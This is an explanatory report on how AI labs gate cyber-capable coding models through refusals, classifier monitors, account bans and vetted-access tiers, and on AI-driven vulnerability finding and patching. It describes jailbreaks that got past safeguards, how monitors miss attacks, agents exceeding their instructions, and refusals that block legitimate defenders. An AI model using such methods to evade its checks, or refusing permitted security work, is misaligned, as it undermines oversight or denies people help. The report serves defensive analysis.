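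The ransomware count doesn't show how much AI has already contributed, because victims seldom learn whether their attackers used a coding agent. To measure that contribution, investigators would have to record whether attackers used one in a large number of break-ins and estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. Dragos made a similar assessment in the case of the Mexican water utility, judging that Claude cut the time needed to develop attack tools from days or weeks to hours.

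## Releasing a model that can attack: refusals, monitoring and vetted access

Suppose two people ask a coding model to reproduce a published flaw in a web server. One runs such a server and wants to know whether last week's patch worked. The other wants to break into a server whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Their requests could be identical, and the same answer could be the most useful one for both. The two cases differ in who owns the server and what each person does next, but the model can't verify either from the prompt.

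OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. If a model's developer refuses all such requests, defenders lose help with securing their own code, but answering all of them also helps attackers. Developers therefore have to decide which abilities to release, to whom and in what order.

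OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards. It released Astra on 3 September 2026, after concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The catastrophes it had in mind were an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. If a criminal used Astra to steal from one small shop, that would break OpenAI's rules but wouldn't prove that the release had failed this standard.

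OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of security organisations first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Three kinds of request

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it divided security requests into three classes. The examples here are illustrations, not OpenAI's own:

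| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Ordinary or educational security help that someone could misuse | Explain why the shop's program shows one customer another customer's invoice |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, large-scale scanning, or an agent's search for vulnerabilities | Spend the night looking for unknown flaws in this database program |
| Harmful action | Unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems | Copy the customer list from a rival shop's server |

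OpenAI trained the model to answer requests in the first class fully and refuse those in the third. OpenAI is less clear about the second class. In one place it says the model gives the most helpful answer it can while leaving out the risky information. In another, it says anyone who logs in can use the advanced abilities by default and must prove their identity only after using them often.

Anthropic's safeguards for its Opus and Sonnet models always block activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk dual-use activities, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic lifts that block for approved users.

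Any such scheme assesses requests one at a time, but the harm usually comes from a series of them. An attacker might split a break-in into many small questions that each look like a low-risk, dual-use request. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks and calls it under-studied.

### The layers, from refusal to identity checks

The first safeguard is to train the model on acceptable and unacceptable requests until it can usually tell them apart and refuse the unacceptable ones. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also used simulated agent tasks, some built from real traffic, because a coding agent can do harm through the commands it runs as well as through what it writes. Astra also has a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers risky, in which it refuses most dual-use work.

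Next, classifiers monitor the session. A fast one checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the material and can block it. OpenAI tested both before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The fast classifier caught at least 90% of cybersecurity material. On deliberately difficult cases, the slower one caught 88.8% of GPT-5.3-Codex's risky responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky.

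Because attacks are rare in real traffic, even an accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches every malicious session but also flags one harmless session in 1,000. It would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. OpenAI chose to catch more attacks and accept more false alarms, and it acknowledges that reviewing them all can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

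GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra have another kind of classifier, which reads patterns inside the model while it generates an answer. If a pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. For Astra, OpenAI also added a monitor that looks for an agent exceeding its instructions, even when the user has done nothing wrong. This monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause the task. Because it runs alongside the agent, some harm may occur before it pauses the task.

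The third layer is enforcement against accounts. OpenAI adds up the warning signs from each account over time, sends serious cases to human reviewers, and can warn, restrict or ban the user. Some accounts belong to companies with thousands of customers, so OpenAI lets these companies label each customer's requests, which allows OpenAI to act against one person. Anthropic launched a similar system in October 2026.

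A developer can also send risky traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes routing suspicious-looking requests to GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. A programmer flagged by mistake can keep working, but this protects others only if the weaker model is much worse at attacking. GPT-5.2 scored well below GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's simulated network scenarios, passing 47% of them, but did at least as well on Irregular's shorter attacks.

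Identity checks, the last layer, let the developer relax the other layers for people with a good reason to do risky work, and make it harder for a banned user to return with a new account. They also depend on the approved person keeping control of the account. The hacktivist in Anthropic's misuse report ran a whole campaign using stolen access keys, so the access programmes now regulate how members log in as well as who they are.

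### From an invitation list to Daybreak

OpenAI began offering vetted access in December 2025 through a small, invitation-only pilot alongside GPT-5.2-Codex. The pilot was for security professionals with a record of reporting flaws responsibly and organisations with a clear professional need.

Trusted Access for Cyber followed on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could now verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. The most permissive models still required an invitation.

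In April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. The model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders study malware. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the expansion as "democratized access" based on objective checks. Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate application form.

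The next specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for a smaller group of highly verified defenders. OpenAI required approved users to have phishing-resistant logins from 1 June, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders a general model with fewer blocks. Daybreak Red adds specialist models for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits. From September, every individual account also needed a hardware security key, a small device the user must have to log in.

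OpenAI measured how often its models complete various security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing an exploit to confirm a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attacker | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The difference between 2.4% and 92% comes almost entirely from permission. A defender outside the programme who asks Astra to confirm a flaw is real will almost never get an exploit, although the model can write one.

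Daybreak Blue barely changes how often GPT-5.6 Sol completes the most dangerous requests, such as linking several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model completed 1.5% of them without Blue and 2.0% with it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, so Red's main advantage is that its model refuses fewer requests.

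### Fable for everyone, Mythos for some

Anthropic gives the two levels of access different names. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos. The same is true of the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which cost the same as each other. Anyone with a paid account can use Fable for a migration, but someone who wants the model to test an exploit may need Mythos.

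At first only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos. Anthropic started the project in April so that organisations responsible for important software could look for flaws before others had equally capable models. By June it had roughly 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

Since October, a wider group has been able to apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers:

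| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing, for up to 75 users | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | Organisations | None |

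An individual proves their identity with a government document and possibly a live photograph. A company that wants Red Team Access must also show that its business is attacking systems with permission, for example through professional accreditation or a redacted report of an earlier test. Its staff must have background checks, and its access keys must change at least every seven days. Extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline remain forbidden in every tier.

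OpenAI and Anthropic now control access in more similar ways than their product names suggest. Both sell the public a restricted version of their best model and relax the restrictions for people they have vetted. OpenAI's top tier also offers models with extra security training, while Anthropic's tiers adjust the safeguards on its ordinary models.

Anthropic also offers a product, Claude Security, that doesn't give the customer control of Mythos. It scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch can't then ask the model for an exploit. But a list of flaws is useful to an attacker if the code also runs on someone else's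 server, so this approach still depends on checking whose code the customer submits.

### How well the layers hold

OpenAI's main test of Astra's refusals used a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models without classifiers or account checks. Other AI models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra's score wasn't just a result of recognising attacks it had been trained on.

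The gap probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat its earlier models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was predictable. Neither figure measures how often the models refuse ordinary malicious requests.

A refusal rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try again. If every attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give the attacker a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may fail every time, while one well-made jailbreak may work on nearly everything. Such a jailbreak is the worse possibility because its inventor can reuse or share it, and the refusal rate on a fixed set of older prompts wouldn't reveal it.

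AISI tested GPT-5.3-Codex in this way, with its monitor switched on. After about ten hours, the testers had found a single message that could get many different forbidden requests past the safeguards. With up to 200 attempts per request, 77.8% of the forbidden requests succeeded at least once.

Testers also got past the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions. Finding the jailbreak took about six hours, according to Digital Today.

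OpenAI's own contractors were slower. Before the GPT-5.3-Codex release, they spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that worked on all six forbidden requests in a set, and found six such jailbreaks. That is about 229 hours each, although OpenAI noticed that the more skilled teams needed less time. This average is a poor guide to safety, because the most skilled attacker determines how soon the first jailbreak is found, and everyone else may then be able to copy it.

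The other layers matter because 200 attempts are conspicuous. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that it gets the account banned, whether or not it succeeds. An attacker who keeps trying until the ban then has this chance of at least one success:

*s* / (*s* + *d* − *sd*)

With *s* at 8.5% and no bans, the attacker eventually succeeds. If each attempt also carries a 20% risk of a ban (an illustrative figure, since OpenAI doesn't publish the rate), the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 32%. Three accounts would raise it to 68%, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open or steal another account.

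Tests of Astra suggest that its safeguards are stronger. OpenAI gave four private companies extra information about which layer had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that both unlocked a range of forbidden work and left the model capable of doing it well. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. In another test, an attacking model could read Astra's answers and adapt, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is more relevant to the threat from a patient attacker than the 91.5% figure.

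The break-in at Hugging Face provides little evidence of how well the layers work, because they were off during that test. OpenAI has since tested its ordinary safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it.

### The cost to legitimate users

Defenders get many refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton describes how Claude Code stopped work and displayed a message that the request appeared to break Anthropic's rules. Helton applied for approval to do dual-use work, and Anthropic granted it a few days later. That delay would be more serious for a company under attack than for a research project.

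According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block doesn't by itself mean the user did anything wrong. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for certain refusals in three categories where it had measured few false alarms. Cybersecurity wasn't one of them, which suggests that false alarms there were still fairly common.

SecurityWeek reported that in early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any handoff to the older Claude Opus 4.8. But that figure covers all kinds of users, and the remaining sessions are likely to be concentrated among security researchers and biologists.

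Safeguards are more likely to interrupt a long coding task by mistake than a short one. OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards might wrongly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks unrelated to security. If a monitor wrongly stopped one step in 10,000, a ten-step task would have a 0.1% chance of interruption and a 1,000-step task about 9.5%. Migrations may be stopped more often than average, because much of the work looks like a search for vulnerabilities.

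The consequences depend on how the customer runs the agent. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue. A task started by another program through OpenAI's API stops. A team that leaves agents working overnight should therefore save the agents' progress often and set an alert for stopped tasks.

### When anyone can download the model

Nearly all these layers run on the developer's computers, so a downloaded open-weight model comes without classifiers, account bans or identity checks. Only its trained refusals remain, and anyone who knows how to fine-tune the model can remove them.

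A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the skill. The Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled its failure rate, but its score was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

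A drop this small is to be expected if hacking relies mostly on general coding skills, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it wanted to sell to programmers. Others could make up for whatever the model did lose by training it further or giving it reference material while it works.

Removing the material has an advantage over a refusal because no prompt can unlock knowledge the model doesn't have. But removal affects every user. OpenAI can restore Astra's abilities for a hospital's security team, while a hospital that uses Kimi gets the same weakened model as everyone else.

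### What governments have asked for

Governments have mostly taken part as testers and advisers. Both AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI used it to find new flaws in real software, and saw that it was still making progress on hard problems after 50 million tokens. The US government also worked with Anthropic on the first release of Mythos 5 and helps review every application for Specialized Access.

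The decision to release Astra was still OpenAI's own, under its Preparedness Framework.

Some laws now apply to such frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law specifies who may use a model to write exploits.

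A company can be held to its own rules only if they are clear. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acknowledged that its framework could be read as requiring safeguards whenever it used a High-capability model internally. It said it had meant only models that could also act on their own for long periods, and promised to clarify the wording. That may well have been the original intention, but a company that can explain what its rule meant after a model has reached the threshold has a good deal of freedom to decide whether the rule applies.

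### Who should have access

OpenAI argues for wide access, saying that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", since small firms and volunteer programmers also maintain software that others rely on. It also expects many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become available soon. Criminals will use those without permission, so while legitimate defenders wait for access, only the attackers' tools will improve.

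The weakness in this argument is that a passport confirms someone's identity but not their intentions. A larger programme also has more accounts to steal. If one approved account in 1,000 were stolen, a programme with 200 accounts would probably lose none, while one with 5,000 would lose about five. Hardware keys and monitoring reduce that risk, and OpenAI limits its most permissive models to fewer people, but it accepts that some bad actors may still gain access.

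Anthropic's case for restricting its early releases was that a few organisations that maintain widely used software can fix flaws for millions of people before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI made a similar argument when it limited access to Astra's cyber abilities. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin says that these abilities will help defenders but could make attackers more effective if OpenAI released them without the right safeguards.

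Those without access can reply that the chosen organisations will look after their own software first. A repaired web browser doesn't protect a regional hospital from an attacker who gets in through its old, custom-built records system. Anthropic has partly accepted this objection by opening its lowest tier to individuals and putting Mythos into other companies' security products.

The case for restriction is strong for the few abilities that Daybreak Red and Specialized Access cover, because most defenders can do without them. It is much weaker for confirming and repairing flaws, where the standard version of Astra refuses legitimate requests. Even for those few abilities, restriction helps only until an open-weight model catches up, and it does little good unless someone uses that time to repair the software.

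## Repairing software as fast as flaws are found

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 reports of possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. This search runs alongside Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders a head start over attackers. The head start is useful only if defenders repair the software before attackers catch up.

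Coding agents should be able to help fix flaws too. A fix is much like a small migration, because the agent has to change one behaviour of a program and keep all the others.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Somebody has to find a flaw, confirm it is real and report it privately to the maintainers. The maintainers, or someone helping them, then write, test and release a repair. The repair takes effect only when the people who run the software install the new version.

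Agents have sped up the early steps most. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Agents search the code, check each suspected flaw, judge whether an attacker could exploit it and draft a patch. One run produced patches for 948 flaws that could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

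Confirming a kernel flaw is easy to automate because the exploit either gives the agent full control or it doesn't. Many other flaws are harder to confirm because they depend on what a program is supposed to allow. One maintainer told Trail of Bits, a security company, that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model.

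Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects repair their code. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, because the models produce many false positives. The engineers reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and reassess how serious each flaw is.

Testing has become faster. Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing laboratory in less than a day, a job it estimates would normally take at least several weeks. Agents also wrote the code to run different implementations of the same protocol side by side and compare their behaviour, which produced results in days instead of weeks or months.

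A small number of maintainers still decide what goes into each release. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of widely used open-source projects, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its vulnerability reports so they have time to design patches. Bloomberg's code owners were a similar bottleneck, but they could delay a build-tool change without leaving a known vulnerability in place.

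### What the programmes have counted

Anthropic and Patch the Planet both publish running totals for open-source software. Anthropic's date from 2 November, while Trail of Bits gives no date for its own:

| Stage | Anthropic's scans | Patch the Planet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Not given |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Not given |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | Not given |
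| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | Not given | 679 |
| Fixes accepted by the project | 629 | 472 |
| Fixes installed by users | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic's rows don't follow a single set of flaws from stage to stage, because it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. The other 1,862 came through the security firms and make up less than a third of the flaws the firms confirmed. Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed count also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

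The backlog of reported flaws without a known fix is growing. On 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over the next 164 days, the totals rose by about 21 reports and three fixes a day, and the backlog grew from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers probably received more reports than the total shows, because Anthropic removed duplicates from it in November. Some of the flaws may have been reported too recently to have been patched.

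Patch the Planet has had 23% of its reported issues fixed, compared with 12% for Anthropic. Its engineers deliver patches as well as reports, and projects have accepted 70% of those patches. But these projects chose to take part, and each gets an engineer for a week, so extending the programme to every project Anthropic has scanned would be expensive. Even with this help, two thirds of the issues still had no patch.

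Project Glasswing's members mostly searched their own software, and their results are separate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. By July the partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Only some partners answered Anthropic's survey, and Anthropic guesses that the true impact is at least five times higher. Neither the May count nor the July count shows how many flaws were repaired.

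Bruce Schneier, a security expert, found the May report hard to believe. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses the second complaint. It lists a cryptographic fingerprint for each of 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, about a fifth of the total. When Anthropic publishes the details of a finding, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic hasn't altered them, but the fingerprint can't show that the flaw was important.

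VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes a more detailed case against the programme. VulnCheck, which tracks the flaws that attackers use, counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes and Anthropic counts 629, because VulnCheck uses only the ledger entries that Anthropic has made public, while Anthropic includes every patch it knows about.

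The low number of attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities, and a programme that fixed flaws before criminals found them would also see few attacks. The low number is still a good reason not to treat every one of the 37,966 findings as an emergency.

VulnCheck's figures for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company lacked people to check all its reports, so in October it began offering projects faster ones that no person had reviewed. Curl's maintainers published 34 of these reports. They decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. The share they confirmed is far below the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed for Anthropic. Some of the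 19 may be real bugs that don't affect security, and curl has already had more scrutiny than most projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the page for projects that want to join, recommends the service only to those that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

### Codex Security and CodeMender

OpenAI's main product for finding and fixing flaws began in October 2025 as Aardvark, an agent based on GPT-5. It became Codex Security in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. It checks code as programmers commit it, and can draft and test a patch. Over 30 days of its trial, it scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). Together, these come to about one flaw per 106 commits.

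By June, Codex Security had scanned 30 million commits in 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks had classified over 500,000 as fixed. The smaller number is more reliable, because an automatic check could count a flaw as fixed if a programmer happened to remove it while deleting an old feature, even if nobody had read the report. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the fixes were for serious flaws.

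Google's CodeMender agent concentrates on repairs. When Google DeepMind introduced it in October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes over six months, some in programs as large as 4.5 million lines. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The 72 are accepted fixes, like the 629 and the 472, but the figure is more than a year old and comes from much weaker models.

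### Why a published fix helps attackers

Suppose the shop repairs the function that let customers read one another's invoices:

```diff
-fn show_invoice(db: &Database, id: u64) -> Option<Invoice> {
-    db.find_invoice(id)
+fn show_invoice(db: &Database, id: u64, user: UserId) -> Option<Invoice> {
+    db.find_invoice(id).filter(|invoice| invoice.owner == user)
 }
```

If other shops use the same open-source program, anyone can read this change and work out that the old version never checked who owned an invoice. Publishing the change therefore makes every shop that hasn't installed the update easier to attack. Most patches are less obvious, and a skilled person might once have needed days or weeks to turn one into an exploit. Agents can now do some of that work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 39% when OpenAI gave it the fixes for recent browser flaws and asked for exploits.

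Maintainers therefore try to keep a serious flaw secret until the fix is ready and then get as many people as possible to install it at once. PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the programming language PHP, shows how hard this has become. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes about two months of private work before the release. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two flaws, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers led the fixes, and companies including Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare other protections.

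News of PHP2Shell got out early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that many people feared attackers using AI would outpace the fixes, and that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. PHP released the emergency fixes on 21 October.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Someone therefore had a working exploit within five days. The two months of preparation probably limited the damage, though the temporary closures may have helped too. Five days is also too short to rule out intruders who broke in quietly and waited.

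Two teams, Calif and Wiz, separately found one of these flaws, which also shows the risk of keeping a flaw secret for long. If they could find it with the tools of mid-2026, so could a criminal group, and each extra week of testing would give that group another week to attack sites whose owners didn't know about it.

### The cost of haste

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic urged developers to release security fixes sooner and organisations to spend less time testing them before installation. Oracle, which makes databases and other business software, has moved to monthly patches for critical flaws.

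Organisations test updates because some of them break things. As an illustration, an organisation that installs 20 urgent updates a month, each with a 1% chance of causing an outage, has an 18% chance of at least one outage in any given month. The director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency to patching, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the same week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, and the NSA's is the only one that an official has blamed on patching.

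AI-written patches can also introduce new vulnerabilities, according to research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited by The Hacker News. Trail of Bits has published a tool that agents can use to check for regressions caused by a security fix. In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to open-source projects, partly to automate scanning and patching. But TNW (2026) reports that a person must still approve every patch in Anthropic's own scanning product.

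A gradual rollout, starting with a few machines for an hour or a day, is a good compromise for most updates. For something like PHP2Shell, a day may be too long. The organisation then has to decide whether an outage or a break-in would be worse, and the answer is probably different for a hospital than for a photo-sharing site.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Patching 948 kernel flaws one at a time requires 948 reviews and doesn't prevent new flaws. A change that makes a class of mistakes impossible, or at least harmless, avoids much of that work.

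Memory flaws are the obvious place to start. Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 entries in the CVE catalogue for flaws its models found. Going by the dashboard's labels, 65 of them involve reading or writing outside a block of memory, or using memory after releasing it. Safe Rust would prevent most of these. Memory flaws are overrepresented in this list, because many of the scanned programs are written in C or C++ and memory errors often cause crashes, which an agent can easily confirm.

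In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme to automate that translation. DARPA wants the output to match what a skilled Rust programmer would write, which is a higher standard than a literal port like Bun's. This is partly for safety, because a tool can translate C into Rust line by line if it puts nearly everything in `unsafe` blocks, but the compiler then has little left to check.

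A port to Rust can still contain memory errors. Two months after Bun's port was merged, about 4% of its Rust code was still unsafe, and an unsafe block had let a memory error past the compiler. Anthropic's list also includes a flaw of this kind, a use of memory after its release in a Rust file from Suricata, a program that monitors networks for attacks.

Google used its CodeMender agent to try a method that takes less work than migrating code to another language. The agent annotated parts of libwebp, a C image library, so that the compiler would add bounds checks to memory accesses. Attackers used a memory flaw in libwebp against iPhones in 2023, and Google says the checks would have made that flaw impossible to exploit. Keeping the library in C avoids most of the risk of a migration, but the checks only protect against out-of-bounds memory access.

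Neither approach would have stopped the two attacks that VulnCheck found. One exploited a flaw that let attackers insert their own database commands into Ghost, a publishing system, and the other exploited a flaw that let them forge a login session on a file server. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but an organisation with a limited budget might do better to check its permissions and passwords before rewriting software in Rust.

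### The post-quantum switch

A program can follow its design perfectly and still be insecure if the mathematics behind the design is flawed. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards. Both have brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

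Quantum computers could in theory break much of today's public-key cryptography, so organisations were already planning to switch to post-quantum algorithms. These rely on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers.

This is a migration across thousands of repositories. A company has to find every place where its software encrypts, signs or verifies data, including inside libraries and devices it bought from others. The new keys and signatures are larger, so some won't fit in older databases or message formats. Both ends of a connection need to support the new method before either can drop the old one. Agents can do much of the searching and editing, but they can't update devices that a supplier controls, such as card readers.

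The switch won't protect everything, either. Anyone who recorded messages encrypted with the old method can still try to read them later. New code can also have ordinary flaws. Anthropic's list includes a memory error in the code for one of the new post-quantum signatures in libgcrypt, a cryptography library.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An attacker needs only one machine that is still running the old version, while defenders have to update all of them. Suppose half of the remaining machines install a fix every *h* days. After *t* days, the share that is still vulnerable is

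2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *h* is 14 days and attackers need 14 days to build an exploit from the fix, half the machines are still vulnerable when the exploit is ready. If an agent builds it in one day, 95% are still vulnerable, and owners would have to install updates 14 times as fast to reduce that to half. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the main argument that attackers gain more in the short run. Agents can directly speed up the attackers' work, whereas much of the defenders' work depends on people who are busy with other tasks.

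Anthropic expects the danger to grow if developers release equally capable models without safeguards against misuse. It says attacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. The damage so far has been more modest. The attackers in the known cases mostly used stolen passwords and older models, and faster patching wouldn't have kept them out.

Defenders have some advantages in the long run. They have the source code and design documents, they can search for flaws before releasing a program, and one good fix protects everyone who installs it. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and developers found and fixed three of them within days of their introduction, so many users probably never received the faulty code. If every project could fix new flaws this quickly, attackers would have to rely on those already in circulation.

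How much each repair hurts attackers depends on whether they would have found the same flaw. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 in all:

total ≈ (100 × 100) / 50

Fixing the 100 flaws one side has found would then remove half of those the other side has. If only two are the same, the estimate is 5,000, and fixing 100 of them would barely matter.

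There is evidence both that different searchers find the same flaws and that many flaws remain after a search. Calif and Wiz found the same PHP flaw. In May, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 had found, two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and OpenAI says this prompted five of the six Firefox entries to withdraw. That suggests several teams were relying on the same flaw. But Patch the Planet also found bugs that several audits and an earlier AI search had missed. In the Linux kernel, OpenAI's models produced 24 exploits for taking full control by June and 948 in the November run. The methods and models differed, but many flaws clearly remained after the first search.

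Defenders could fix old flaws quickly and still fall behind if they don't check new code equally well. Agents now write a lot of the world's code, and in the benchmark built from real vulnerabilities, the best agent's code was both working and secure only a quarter of the time.

People who expect defenders to win usually assume that installing patches will get faster too. OpenAI talks about patching "at machine speed", which is realistic for a browser, since it updates itself, and for a large cloud company that can test an update and install it across its servers in a day. It is much less realistic for a factory controller or a hospital's old records system, whose supplier may no longer exist. OpenAI accepts that some systems can't be patched without disrupting essential services, and advises their owners to use other protections and verify that they work. A hospital could, for example, let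 only a few computers connect to the old system and watch those closely until it can afford a replacement.
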